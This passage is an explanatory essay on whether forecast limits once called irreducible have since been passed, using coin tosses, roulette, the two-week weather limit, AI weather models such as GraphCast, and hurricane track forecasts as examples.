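# How Often Forecast Uncertainty Called Irreducible Was Later Reduced

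## What does it mean to call the uncertainty in a forecast irreducible?

The uncertainty in a forecast is irreducible if no further data, theory or computing could remove it. Scientists who make forecasts have sometimes published declared limits, which are claims that nobody can forecast a stated quantity at all, or that nobody can do so beyond a stated horizon or accuracy. Meteorologists have long put the limit for daily weather at about two weeks, and some seismologists have argued that individual earthquakes cannot be reliably predicted at all. Scientists who declare a limit usually believe that the remaining uncertainty is irreducible, which is a much stronger belief than that nobody has removed it yet. The two beliefs are easy to confuse because, when the limit is declared, nobody has removed the uncertainty in either case.

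### Chance and ignorance

Textbooks distinguish aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance in the process itself, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the forecaster's ignorance. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with a coin toss, for which even the best model gives only a probability for each side. Someone who knows no Swahili may be just as unsure whether *kichwa* means "head" or "tail", but can look the word up in a dictionary. On this account, only the aleatory part of an uncertainty is irreducible.

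Some of the uncertainty about a coin toss, the standard example of pure chance, can be reduced. A panel reviewing a method for estimating earthquake hazard observed, in the National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, that the uncertainty is aleatory before the coin goes up and epistemic once it has landed out of sight. The amount of uncertainty is the same, and a rational person would bet no differently. In the standard physical account, the flip is deterministic and only appears random because of small differences in starting position, force and spin. Persi Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery argued in 2007 that a coin should land on the side it started from about 51% of the time, because a slight wobble keeps that side up for a little more of the flight. *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started* (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 48 people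 and 350,757 tosses. The coins came up heads 50.0% of the time and landed on their starting side 50.8% of the time. Someone who sees which side is up before the toss can therefore predict the result slightly better than someone who does not.

Tossing more coins would not have been enough to show it. The statistician Karl Pearson tossed a coin 24,000 times in the nineteenth century and got 12,012 tails. Bartoš and colleagues note that such early series cannot test the wobble theory, mostly because nobody recorded how each landing compared with its start. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) generalizes the point with a constructed case in which some ignorance remains after unlimited data of one kind but disappears after a single observation of another. It concludes that whether an uncertainty is reducible depends on the kinds of data somebody is able to collect.

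Reliability engineers use a definition that openly depends on the modeller's judgement. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) calls an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it and aleatory if the modeller foresees none. The label "aleatory" therefore depends partly on what one person could foresee at one time, and later events can prove that person wrong.

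### Putting a number on predictability

Information theory measures uncertainty by entropy. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Zhuang and Sornette (2026), in *How to quantify earthquake predictability?*, define the predictability of a process as the gap between the entropy of a completely random process and the entropy of the real one. For a coin, complete randomness means a fair coin, with an entropy of ln 2, or 0.693 nats. A coin with a 25% chance of heads has an entropy of

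−(0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75) = 0.562 nats

so it is about 0.131 nats more predictable than the fair one. Nobody can call every toss of it correctly. But a person who knows the odds will do better over many tosses than a person who assumes fifty-fifty, and 0.131 nats per toss is the most they can gain on average.

That maximum is the coin's intrinsic predictability, which is how well the best possible forecaster could do given the process and the obtainable information. Practical predictability is how well existing methods and data do now. Suppose a forecaster has watched only a few tosses of the same coin and puts the chance of heads at 40%. The usual penalty for a probability forecast is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. This forecaster's average penalty is 0.612 nats, against 0.693 for the person who says fifty-fifty, a gain of 0.081 out of a possible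 0.131. The missing 0.050 comes from not knowing the coin's true bias, and more tosses would remove it. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz drew the same distinction for the atmosphere in 1982, in a passage that *Lorenz's View on the Predictability Limit of the Atmosphere* (2023) quotes. He said that the instability of the air sets an upper bound on predictability and the skill of current forecasting procedures sets a lower one.

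What about the 0.562 nats that remain even for someone who knows the odds exactly? They remain for someone who knows *only* the odds. Zhuang and Sornette write the value of an extra observation W, for forecasting an outcome X, as

I(W; X) = H(X) − H(X | W)

which is the entropy of the outcome before the observation minus the entropy left after it. Only observations available before the event count. For an ordinary coin, seeing the starting side is worth about 0.0001 nats, which is next to nothing. One of the 48 tossers, however, had coins land on their starting side in 60.1% of 2,800 tosses, and if that rate held, the same glance would be worth about 0.02 nats.

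Observation improves prediction more in roulette. The mathematician Henri Poincaré used the game to show how a tiny change in starting speed turns a win into a loss, and he assumed that the differences that mattered would be too small to measure. Small and Tse (2012), in *Predicting the outcome of roulette*, measured them by timing the revolutions of the ball and wheel, then calculated roughly where the ball would drop. They had time to do this before betting because casinos traditionally accept bets for some time after the ball is moving. Their bets had an expected return of at least 18%, whereas a random bet on a European wheel loses 2.7% on average.

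Smith (2006), in *Predictability past, predictability present*, asks what odds would be fair in roulette at the moment betting closes. Before the ball is released, equal odds on every number are arguably fair. By the close of betting, the fair odds depend on the size of the gambler's computer, their knowledge of mechanics, and the particular wheel and ball. The amount of uncertainty in the spin, including any irreducible part, can therefore be defined only after specifying what information the forecaster has.

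### Skill, and how to test for it

Skill is how much a forecast improves on a baseline, a simple rule that takes no expertise, such as the long-run average or "no change". In the 25% coin example above, the baseline was fifty-fifty, and the forecaster who said 40% had a skill of 0.081 nats. Lead time is the time between a forecast and the event it predicts. A forecast made while the coin is in the air has a shorter lead time than one made before the toss, and it can draw on more information.

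Leonard Smith, a statistician at the London School of Economics, used an imaginary betting game on the temperature at Heathrow airport to show how the three ideas interact. The player bets £100 a day for a year, dividing the money according to the European weather centre's ensemble forecast, a set of about fifty simulations. When the house set its odds from 17 years of past temperatures, the three-day forecasts won almost £5,000 and the ten-day forecasts about £1,000. When the house instead used a single high-resolution forecast, with allowance for its usual errors, Smith reports that the three-day forecasts won over £2,000 and the ten-day forecasts over £5,000. A claim that skill fades by some lead time is therefore incomplete without a stated baseline.

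Whether a forecast was made before the outcome was known also matters. A hindcast is a forecast of a past period, made after the outcome was known. "Bet on the starting side" would have done very well on the 2,800 tosses of the person with the 60.1% record, but a gambler could pick out that person only after seeing everyone's results. The most extreme of 48 records probably owes something to luck, and Bartoš and colleagues found that the same-side bias shrank as people tossed more. In a prospective test, the forecaster fixes the forecast before the outcomes occur. The 51% prediction passed such a test, since its three proposers published it years before the tosses that confirmed it. Some fields can run few prospective tests. Smith observes that a climate model makes forecasts fifty years ahead, but its makers consider it obsolete within a year or two.

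### Limits of the model and limits of the world

Scientists calculate theoretical limits on forecasting by starting a model from two nearly identical states and seeing how long the two runs stay close. Smith's main argument is that the answer is correct for the model, but correct for the world only in what Smith calls the perfect model scenario, the fiction that the model *is* the system. Real models suffer from model inadequacy, which means that even the best parameter values would not make them right. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) classes doubts of this sort as ontological uncertainty, doubt about whether the analyst has chosen adequate variables and categories. Smith concludes that later forecasters with better models may forecast beyond a theoretical limit calculated today.

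The coin shows how this can happen. A forecaster who believes in a 40% chance of heads would calculate the coin's predictability as 0.020 nats and declare that the limit. Yet with the same wrong belief, the forecaster already gains 0.081 nats on the real coin. Zhuang and Sornette use this mismatch as a diagnostic. When a model forecasts real data better than data it generated itself, the real system has structure that the model lacks, and forecasts can still improve. The calculated limit can also be too high. A forecaster who believed in a 10% chance of heads would calculate 0.368 nats of predictability, nearly three times what exists. Smith's argument therefore means that a limit calculated in an imperfect model is not authoritative, but it gives no reason to expect the true limit to be higher.

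Calling a system chaotic doesn't settle the question either. Chaos means that very small errors grow exponentially on average over very long periods. *Predictability and Chaos* (Smith, 2003) shows how little this average tells us about error growth at any given time. For example, an error that halves in nine steps out of ten and grows about half-a-million-fold in the tenth has the same average growth as one that doubles at every step, even though the forecast is getting better most of the time.

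Smith supplies part of a serious case that some uncertainty is irreducible. Suppose a forecaster has a perfect model of a chaotic system and an infinitely long record of past observations, each with a small error. One can prove that several present states will still fit the whole record equally well. Those states have different futures, so even this forecaster can give only probabilities. Better modelling cannot remove this limit, because the model is already perfect. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) goes further. It accepts that a die roll is random only relative to models that leave out the die's exact motion, but holds that some randomness in fundamental physics is built into the theory itself. Whether that is so depends on the interpretation of quantum mechanics. *Aleatoric Uncertainty Is A Skill Issue*, an online essay, points out that the Copenhagen interpretation treats measurement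 as a source of true chance, while the many-worlds and Bohmian interpretations are deterministic. The choice among the three matters little for forecasting, because none of them gives the forecaster any extra data.

### Four grounds for declaring a limit

Claimed limits on forecasts vary considerably in how well they are supported. The strongest support is a proof from assumptions, like the one about imperfect observations of a chaotic system. A better model cannot overturn a valid proof, but critics can show that an assumption fails in a particular case. They can also change the conditions. More precise instruments, for example, may extend the useful forecast horizon while leaving the proof intact.

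All of Smith's objections apply to a calculation made inside a model. The two-week limit on weather forecasts was first calculated this way, and the 1966 report behind it explicitly described its result as "based on the most realistic of the general circulation models available".

Others call uncertainty irreducible because forecasts have stopped improving. Such a plateau is direct evidence only about predictability in practice. Forecasters may have reached the limit of what can be predicted, or they may all have been using the same data. From the Count de Buffon in the eighteenth century to John Kerrich in the twentieth, experimenters tossed coins thousands of times and counted heads and tails. Those counts could not reveal the same-side bias, however many tosses they included, because they left out which side faced up before each toss.

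The last ground for calling uncertainty irreducible is a long run of failed attempts to reduce it. In the earthquake prediction debate of the late 1990s, some participants pointed to decades of fruitless searching for reliable warning signs. Such failures are stronger evidence if the attempts were varied. For example, the failure of many roulette systems that ignore the ball's motion is not evidence that timing the ball would fail.

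### Four verdicts

We can tell whether a declared limit on forecasting held only if later forecasts have the same target. Otherwise a forecaster can claim to have broken the limit by forecasting something easier.

| Verdict | Meaning | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Stood | The limit still holds | Serious attempts on the same target since the declaration, with no reliable skill beyond the limit |
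| Moved | Forecasters now forecast the same target beyond the limit | Skill against a stated baseline, preferably in prospective tests; a hindcast alone is weak support |
| Replaced | The original target is still out of reach, but a related one, usually a probability, is not | Demonstrated skill on the new target, and none on the old |
| Contested | Experts disagree | Informed specialists who draw opposite conclusions about the same target |

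"Stood" is the hardest of these verdicts to justify, because a limit that nobody has tried to pass looks the same as one that nobody can pass. The choice between "moved" and "replaced" can depend on a single word of the original claim. According to a saying attributed to Albert Einstein, no one can win at roulette without stealing from the table. Judged by expected winnings, Small and Tse moved that limit. Poincaré's example, however, concerned red against black. Those colours alternate around the wheel, so knowing roughly where the ball will drop helps little with a bet on colour, and the fair verdict on Poincaré's limit is "replaced".

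## Has the two-week limit on weather forecasts been broken?

No weather service yet issues a useful single forecast of a particular day's weather more than about two weeks ahead, so in practice the limit has held for sixty years. Probabilistic forecasts are useful somewhat further ahead. Specialists disagree about whether the atmosphere itself imposes the limit. In 2026 two researchers reported simulations that followed the real weather for almost four weeks, but the researchers had to know the later weather to choose each simulation's starting conditions.

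### Where the two weeks came from

The two-week figure dates from a 1966 report by a US National Academy of Sciences panel under the meteorologist Jule Charney, which was assessing plans to observe the global atmosphere. Several groups had recently built general circulation models, which simulate wind and temperature over the globe. They ran their models from pairs of slightly different starting states, and the panel compared how fast the two simulations in each pair diverged.

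The results varied widely, according to passages collected in a 2024 review, *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit*. In one set of runs, all predictability in the Northern Hemisphere was gone after 19, 26 or 29 days, depending on the shape of the initial error. In Joseph Smagorinsky's model, small errors grew slowly for a month, while the simulated weather almost repeated itself, and then began to double every six or seven days. The panel said this was not much like the real atmosphere. It settled on a doubling time of five days, relying mainly on a model from the University of California, Los Angeles, and put the limit at "about two weeks in the winter and somewhat longer in the summer". Even the seasonal difference is doubtful, since a 1987 study of European forecasts found that predictability lasts longer in winter, according to Buizza and Leutbecher (2015) in *The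 Forecast Skill Horizon*.

The step from five days to two weeks is simple arithmetic. Suppose that a forecast starts with an error e, that errors double every d days, and that the forecast is worthless once the error reaches L, the typical difference between two weather maps picked at random. The forecast then lasts for

T = d × log₂(L / e)

With d at five days, two weeks is 2.8 doublings, so the starting error must have been about a seventh of L. Each halving of that error adds five days to the horizon, so one halving extends it to 19 days and two extend it to 24. A thousandfold improvement in the observations would add 50 days. By this arithmetic, the two-week figure reflects how well people could observe the atmosphere in the 1960s, and better instruments could always extend it.

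Later estimates of the error doubling time were shorter than five days. Smagorinsky got three days from a more detailed model in 1969. Lorenz (1982), in *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model*, got 2.4 days, and Adrian Simmons and Anthony Hollingsworth found values as low as 1.5 days in 2002. If Charney's panel had used 1.5 days with the same starting error, it would have put the limit at about four days.

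Lorenz's 1982 estimate came from 100 days of real forecasts by the European weather centre. He compared forecasts issued on different days for the same date, using maps of the height at which air pressure falls to 500 millibars, roughly halfway up through the mass of the atmosphere. He assumed that an error E grows more slowly as it nears its ceiling:

dE/dt = aE − bE²

The best fit had a ceiling of about 110 metres. With this equation, a 25-metre error takes 3.6 days to double because its growth is already slowing, and Lorenz measured about 3.5 days. The error reaches 95% of the ceiling in about 14 days. Lorenz concluded that a perfect model should eventually give skilful forecasts more than two weeks ahead, but he called this the optimistic view. The pessimistic view was that estimates of error growth would keep getting faster as models became more realistic, and the 2002 estimate was indeed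 faster. After correcting for their model's systematic errors, Simmons and Hollingsworth nevertheless found evidence of skill out to about three weeks.

### Why better observations might stop helping

A doubling time of several days applies only to large weather systems. Errors in structures the size of thunderstorms double within minutes. *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence* (2026) points out that the large-scale figure therefore shows only the slowest rate at which errors grow. In 1969 Lorenz calculated how errors spread from small structures to large ones in a simplified atmosphere divided into 21 size bands, the smallest about 38 metres. In his model, individual clouds were predictable for about an hour, ordinary weather systems for a few days and the largest patterns for a few weeks. In one configuration the overall limit was 16.8 days.

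An error takes about as long to spread to the next size up as an eddy of its own size takes to turn over, and small eddies turn over quickly. Suppose that a network observes everything down to 1,000 kilometres across, and that errors at that size take seven days to ruin the forecast of the largest patterns. A finer network pushes the starting errors down to smaller structures. If each refinement buys half as much time as the one before, the horizon in days is

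7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + 0.875 + …

which approaches 14 and never gets there. *Revisiting Lorenz's and Lilly's Empirical Formulas for Predictability Estimates* (2024) describes how the meteorologist Douglas Lilly built a convergent series of this type from turnover times.

How fast the terms shrink depends on how the atmosphere's energy is spread over different sizes of motion. If k is the number of waves that fit around the globe, and the energy at k falls off as k to the power −p, then turnover time varies as k to the power (p − 3)/2. For motions smaller than a few hundred kilometres, p is about 5/3, so halving the size multiplies the turnover time by 0.63. Each time the smallest observed size shrinks by a factor of about 2.8, the forecast therefore gains half as much time as it did from the previous refinement. After nine such refinements, the imaginary network would be tracking eddies less than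 100 metres across, and the horizon would still be 20 minutes short of 14 days. For the largest motions, p is about 3, so every step adds the same amount of time and the sum has no upper bound. The case for a fixed limit therefore depends on what happens at small scales.

Lorenz remarked in 1969 that, if the theory were right, one flap of a sea gull's wings would change the weather forever. The gull later became a butterfly, and "butterfly effect" now often means any sensitivity to small changes. Tim Palmer argued in Physics Today in 2024 that Lorenz had meant something more specific. Lorenz's 1972 talk, which made the butterfly famous, discussed his 1969 result that reducing the initial error cannot extend the forecast horizon beyond a finite time. His better-known 1963 chaos model has no such limit because it has no interacting scales.

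Lorenz was open about how weak the support for the limit was. In one 1969 paper he put the intrinsic range at "perhaps three weeks" and said that his conclusions were "based upon a number of assumptions which cannot be rigorously defended". He was also "somewhat reluctant to name a maximum range of predictability without including a safety factor". The 21-band model left out friction and the instability that feeds most mid-latitude storms, and it treated the atmosphere as statistically the same everywhere. Lorenz had acknowledged some of these shortcomings by 1996. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* likens the limit to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, because both are extrapolations from experience rather than fundamental physics.

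### How far forecasts reach now

Forecasters usually call a single forecast useful while its anomaly correlation is at least 0.6. This score measures how well the forecast's departures from normal match the real ones, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. According to WeatherNation's *Predictability Limit*, day-to-day forecasts for the middle latitudes are reliable for nine or ten days. The article describes a 2019 study in which Fuqing Zhang and colleagues started two leading physics-based models from near-perfect weather data. Cutting the starting error to a tenth of its present size extended the reliable range by four or five days, to about 15.

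The size of that gain doesn't prove a ceiling exists. A tenfold cut is 3.3 halvings, which would add the same five days if errors always doubled every 1.5 days. A ceiling requires errors to grow faster as they get smaller, and Falko Judt found this in 2018 using a global model detailed enough to simulate thunderstorm systems. In similar experiments by Judt and by Tobias Selz, errors levelled off after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics. These results still come from models, but the models include the storms that Lorenz had to leave out.

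Probability forecasts are already useful beyond two weeks. Buizza and Leutbecher compared a year of the European centre's ensembles with the long-run distribution of weather for the place and season. The ensembles were significantly better than that distribution for 16 to 23 days, depending on the quantity being forecast, and for longer when forecasting averages over a region or several days. A single forecast is useful for ten days, but some of the difference comes from using an easier test, since an ensemble passes if it beats the long-run distribution at all.

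It isn't clear that tiny disturbances, such as the flap of a butterfly's wings, limit today's forecasts. In ensemble forecasts of two winter storms, Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that most of the initial uncertainty was at the longest wavelengths. Better observation of large-scale patterns might therefore help more than tracking individual clouds.

Physics World's *How far ahead can we predict the weather?* describes a much higher estimate by Zoltan Toth and Wei Zhang, who put the maximum at 129 days, give or take seven. Sunlight carries quantum randomness into the atmosphere, and they argue that predictability runs out only when incoming energy has replaced all the energy the atmosphere holds. Their argument is weak where it equates energy turnover with loss of predictability, an idea Toth calls "a conceptual realization, which came to us intuitively". A small disturbance can send a storm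 down a different track without replacing much of its energy, so 129 days may be a valid upper bound but far longer than any forecaster could reach.

### Starting conditions chosen with hindsight

In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) asked whether any starting state would let a model follow the real weather for more than two weeks. They used GraphCast, a Google DeepMind neural network trained on weather records from 1979 to 2015. The version they used divides the globe into cells one degree across, or about 110 kilometres at the equator, and forecasts in six-hour steps.

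They ran GraphCast from 732 starting times, two for every day of 2020. Each run started from ERA5, the European centre's reconstruction of past weather, and they measured how far the forecast departed from ERA5 over the following days. Because GraphCast is a neural network, they could calculate how changing each number in the starting state would alter the total error. They adjusted every number slightly in the direction that reduced the error, reran the forecast, and repeated this up to 100 times. They first fitted two days of weather, then lengthened the period three days at a time, up to 14 days.

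After ten days, the tuned forecasts' squared error was on average 86% lower than the untuned forecasts', so the typical error was about 63% lower. Tuning reduced the squared error in every case, by 77% to 91%. For 61 of the starting times, Vonich and Hakim used more precise arithmetic and fitted 32 days. These runs were about as accurate after 15 days as the untuned runs were after five. Their anomaly correlation stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days and was still statistically distinguishable from that of the untuned forecasts at 33 days.

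They then gave the 732 tuned starting states to Pangu-Weather, a neural network from Huawei with a different design. At four days the squared error fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast, and some forecasts got worse. The gap suggests that much of the tuning had compensated for GraphCast's own faults, though part of it has other causes. For example, Pangu-Weather takes in one starting time where GraphCast takes two, so it received only half of each tuned state. In an earlier study of a single heatwave, Vonich and Hakim had found similar gains in both models and concluded that such faults played little part, but the larger sample suggests they mattered more.

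These forecasts are hindcasts that nobody could have issued at the time, because the tuning used the same weather they were meant to predict. All but the last day of the reported skill falls inside the 32 days that Vonich and Hakim had fitted. The shorter runs stayed more accurate than the untuned ones for about two weeks after their fitted period ended, but a run steered to nearly the right state on day 14 is in much the same position as a fresh forecast issued that day.

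Corrections learned from past cases seem to be of little use in new forecasts. Vonich and Hakim tried adding the average correction to the starting data for every forecast, and it reduced the error by only 1–2% over 30 days. The rest of each correction was specific to that day's weather, and corrections to temperature and wind lost most of their resemblance to earlier ones within a day or two. The corrections were also about as small as the existing uncertainty in that data, so forecasters could not have identified them from today's observations. Fitting more than 14 days required adjustments too fine for ordinary 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven significant digits, a precision no weather instrument reaches.

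The result still matters for the intrinsic limit. GraphCast's grid is far too coarse to represent a thunderstorm. If Lorenz was right, the missing details should have changed the large-scale weather within about two weeks, and no forecast from a coarse starting state should have tracked it for a month. Vonich and Hakim found starting states that produced such forecasts for every date they tried. They think the most natural explanation is that the real atmosphere is predictable at large scales for at least a month, and that errors in small structures affect large ones only weakly.

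A sceptic can reply that the tuning could adjust more than ten million numbers for each start, and that some of those adjustments may have reproduced changes actually caused by small-scale weather. Vonich and Hakim note that this is only 1.6% of the numbers the tuning had to match. But weather at neighbouring places and times is strongly correlated, so the numbers to be matched contained much less independent information than their count implies.

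In *Exploring the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with Machine Learning Models*, Hakim, Vonich and Snyder (2025) offered an interpretation that fits both readings. In some chaotic systems, a calculated path with a small error at every step stays close to a true path that began from a slightly different state. Mathematicians call this shadowing, and the tuned GraphCast runs may shadow the atmosphere in a similar way. But forecasters can't tell which starting state will produce such a run until they know how the weather turned out. Hakim and colleagues called reconstructing past weather "a compelling application" of the method and its use in forecasting "less clear".

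### AI models without the butterfly effect

If GraphCast lacks the rapid growth of tiny errors that limits real forecasts, its long runs are weaker evidence about the atmosphere. Selz and George Craig raised this problem for AI weather models in 2023. They started Pangu-Weather from states that differed by tiny amounts and compared it with a physics-based model. In the physics-based model, the smallest errors grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two and began to catch up with larger ones. In Pangu-Weather, small errors grew at the same steady rate as large ones. In 2026 Selz and Craig reported similar behavior in AI models of several other designs. When Vonich and Hakim ran a similar test on GraphCast, the added errors first shrank and then doubled about once a day, without the rapid initial growth.

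Newer AI models that generate ensembles may share the defect, though there is less evidence for this. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examined four of them on a single date in June 2021, when many storms were over North America. At a scale of about 400 kilometres, three of the four began with as much spread as the European centre's ensemble, so their spread had little room to grow. The fourth, NeuralGCM, began with less than a tenth as much, and its spread did not catch up.

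Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trace the missing butterfly effect in AI weather models to the training data in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*. The models usually learn from weather maps that are hours apart and omit small, fast motions. They can learn the average effect of those motions on large weather systems without learning how errors in the small motions multiply. On this account, the omission helps explain why the models forecast so well, even though earlier theory implied that they would need 10³⁰ years of records.

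Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested the idea on a toy model of the atmosphere with eight slow variables and 256 fast ones. They trained networks of identical design on data with different amounts of detail. Those trained only on the slow variables, sampled at widely spaced times, forecast them well and showed no butterfly effect. When networks were trained on the full data, their errors grew rapidly, much as in the toy model's own equations, and their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

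Pangu-Weather allowed a similar comparison with real weather, since it consists of four separately trained networks that step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. The 24-hour network gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The one-hour network's forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days, but its small errors grew much faster than its large ones, as they do in physics-based models. This comparison is harder to interpret than the one with the toy model, because the one-hour network needs 24 steps for each day of forecast, which gives its own mistakes more chances to build up. It also generated small-scale variations almost absent from real data. Hassanzadeh and colleagues don't claim that it has the true butterfly effect.

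Their third test was to train networks to run the weather backwards. Friction and mixing destroy information about the past, so a physics-based model run in reverse quickly becomes unstable. But a network trained on ordinary coarse data usefully reconstructed the weather up to 6.5 days back, while the equivalent forecast was useful up to 9.1 days ahead. In the toy atmosphere, networks could no longer run backwards once the training data were complete. AI models appear to learn an atmosphere that is smoother and less sensitive to small errors than the real one.

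These findings undercut any attempt to measure the atmosphere's predictability limit by watching errors grow inside an AI model. They matter less for Vonich and Hakim's result, because they compared their runs with real weather rather than with other GraphCast runs. Vonich and Hakim suggest that AI models may lack rapid small-scale growth because it matters little for large weather patterns. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also allow that disagreement with a physics-based model does not by itself make an AI model wrong. It remains unresolved how strongly small-scale errors affect large-scale weather in the real atmosphere. The effect is strong in physics-based models, but those models are also imperfect.

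### The verdict

Charney's panel declared a two-week limit on deterministic forecasts, which give a single prediction of the actual state of the atmosphere. That limit has held, since nobody has shown useful skill beyond two weeks in deterministic forecasts issued before the event. Ensembles now provide informative probabilities for 16 to 23 days, but those probabilities are a different target, so "replaced" fits best of the four verdicts.

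The stronger claim, that even the best possible forecast would fail at about two weeks, is contested. Physics-based estimates of the limit mostly fall between 15 days and a little over three weeks, so two weeks was probably somewhat low even if Lorenz was right about the mechanism. Vonich and Hakim have given good reason to doubt that the mechanism is as strict as Lorenz supposed. They have not shown that the limit is a month, because they found their starting states with hindsight, and fitting those states to the later weather may partly explain the forecasts' success.

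*New weather model may finally offer a reliable six-week forecast* (Paul, October 2026) presents a new model as a challenge to fifty years of chaos theory. To move the two-week limit, six-week forecasts would have to describe the weather on particular days and beat the long-run average in a test where the forecasts were fixed in advance. Predicting whether a whole week will be warmer than usual would not move the limit, because Charney's panel never said that was impossible.

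## What became of other limits declared for weather and climate?

Forecasters have passed four of five other limits declared for weather and climate since the early 1990s, although the evidence for El Niño and European winters comes mostly from hindcasts. Experts still disagree about the fifth, a limit on how precisely anyone can estimate the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide.

### Hurricane tracks

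The US National Hurricane Center measures the error in a track forecast as the distance between the forecast and actual positions of a storm's centre. In the Atlantic, the average error three days ahead fell from about 300 nautical miles in 1990 to 100 in 2016 (a nautical mile is 1.85 kilometres). At that rate, the error would have reached zero within a decade or two, so the improvement had to slow at some point. Landsea and Cangialosi (2018), both on the Center's staff, suggested in *Have We Reached the Limits of Predictability for Tropical Cyclone Track Forecasting?* that it already had. Emanuel (2017) had made a similar claim in a conference talk, *Tropical Cyclone Prediction and Predictability*.

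Part of Landsea and Cangialosi's evidence was that five-day track errors stopped falling in both the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific from 2012 to 2016. Atlantic forecasts also stopped improving relative to the standard baseline, a simple model that uses only the behaviour of past storms and the current storm's motion. The two researchers also calculated a limit by taking a published estimate that small track errors double every 40 hours and applying it to the typical error at 12 hours. The resulting minimum error was only slightly below the errors at the time, and forecasts would have reached it within five seasons if the long-term trend had continued. If errors instead doubled every 30 hours, Atlantic forecasts were already at the limit.

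Landsea and Cangialosi acknowledged that five seasons were too few to test for statistical significance. They also mentioned that an earlier calculation had put the minimum error for three-day forecasts at about 120 nautical miles, which the Center had since beaten. Fewer very bad forecasts might have lowered the average error further, but they doubted that this was possible. For Tropical Storm Debby in 2012, nearly all runs of the American model sent the storm east-northeast, while most runs of the European model left it almost stationary or sent it west. The official three-day error was about triple the recent average. They thought such cases might be inherently unpredictable, because small differences in the storm or its surroundings determine which way it goes.

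Zoltan Toth, who later helped produce the 129-day estimate for weather in general, co-wrote a reply. Zhou and Toth (2020), in *On the Prospects for Improved Tropical Cyclone Track Forecasts*, assumed that track errors grow by the same factor every day and that starting errors shrink by the same fraction every year. They also allowed for mistakes in the recorded storm positions that the Center uses to score its forecasts. Their best fit had errors growing 1.454-fold a day, from a starting error equivalent to 27.8 nautical miles in 2017. After five days that gives

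27.8 × 1.454⁵ ≈ 181 nautical miles

The starting error had been shrinking by about 4% a year. At that rate, it takes a little over nine years to offset one day of error growth, so forecasts should gain roughly a day of lead time per decade. This model had only four adjustable numbers but accounted for 89% of the variation in 17 seasons of errors. Zhou and Toth concluded that short trend lines like the one for 2012–16 were too noisy to extrapolate. For their own projection, they assumed that investment in forecasting would continue at its past rate and that errors wouldn't begin to grow faster as they got smaller. They thought the second assumption was safe for 25 to 30 years.

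The plateau in the Atlantic did not last. In 2024 the Center's forecasts set accuracy records at all eight lead times from 12 hours to five days, according to *Forecast Verification Report 2024 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi and Martinez, 2025). Cangialosi also co-wrote the 2018 article. That season's storms were slightly easier to forecast than usual, since the baseline model's errors were 3–11% below their five-year average. But the official five-day error was 39% below its average, so easy storms explain only a small part of the improvement.

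Landsea and Cangialosi thought the 12-hour error was unlikely to fall much without better ways of locating storms. In 2024 it was a record low of 19 nautical miles. If that error had doubled every 40 hours, it would have reached 123 nautical miles by the fifth day, and the actual five-day error was 115. Their estimate of how fast errors grow may therefore have been about right, with the forecasts improving because they started from a smaller error.

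The 2025 results were more mixed. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season*, found that Atlantic errors were below their five-year averages at every lead time but set no records. The five-day error rose to 162 nautical miles. Zhou and Toth's formula gives about 137 for 2024 and 132 for 2025, which was too high for 2024 and too low for 2025 but close to the average error over the two years. In the eastern Pacific, where forecasts had improved little in the years up to 2024, the 2025 forecasts set records at lead times from one to five days.

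The Center also began using AI models in 2025. In the Atlantic, the average of Google DeepMind's ensemble slightly outperformed the official forecast from 12 to 72 hours ahead. The gap has since widened, according to figures in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). Up to 6 September 2026, DeepMind's five-day errors in the Atlantic and Pacific combined were as much as 30% smaller than the Center's. The official forecasts cannot have been at the limit of predictability if another forecast of the same storms was that much more accurate. Much of this evidence must come from the Pacific, because the Atlantic had only ten named storms all season, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026). DeepMind's forecasts also change more from one run to the next, which makes them harder to use when deciding whether to evacuate.

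The verdict on hurricane tracks is "moved". It took six years in the Atlantic and seven in the eastern Pacific.

### Forecasting from past records alone

The success of AI models was surprising partly because meteorologists had good reason to think past weather was a poor guide to future weather. The obvious way to use old records is to find a day when the atmosphere looked as it does now and see what happened next. Lorenz tried this in 1969 with five years of twice-daily maps of the Northern Hemisphere and found "numerous mediocre analogues but no truly good ones", as Platzer, Yiou and colleagues recount in *Probability distributions for analog-to-target distances* (2021).

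In 1994 the meteorologist Huug van den Dool calculated how long a weather archive would have to be to contain two maps of an area the size of the Northern Hemisphere that agreed within the observational error of the time. He found that it would have to cover about 10³⁰ years, far longer than the universe's age of about 10¹⁰ years.

The number is so large because a good match has to agree in many independent respects at once. Suppose a weather map has N independent features, and that two random maps have a chance α of agreeing on any one of them. They agree on all of them with probability αᴺ. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one match, a forecaster needs an archive of about

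L = 3 / αᴺ

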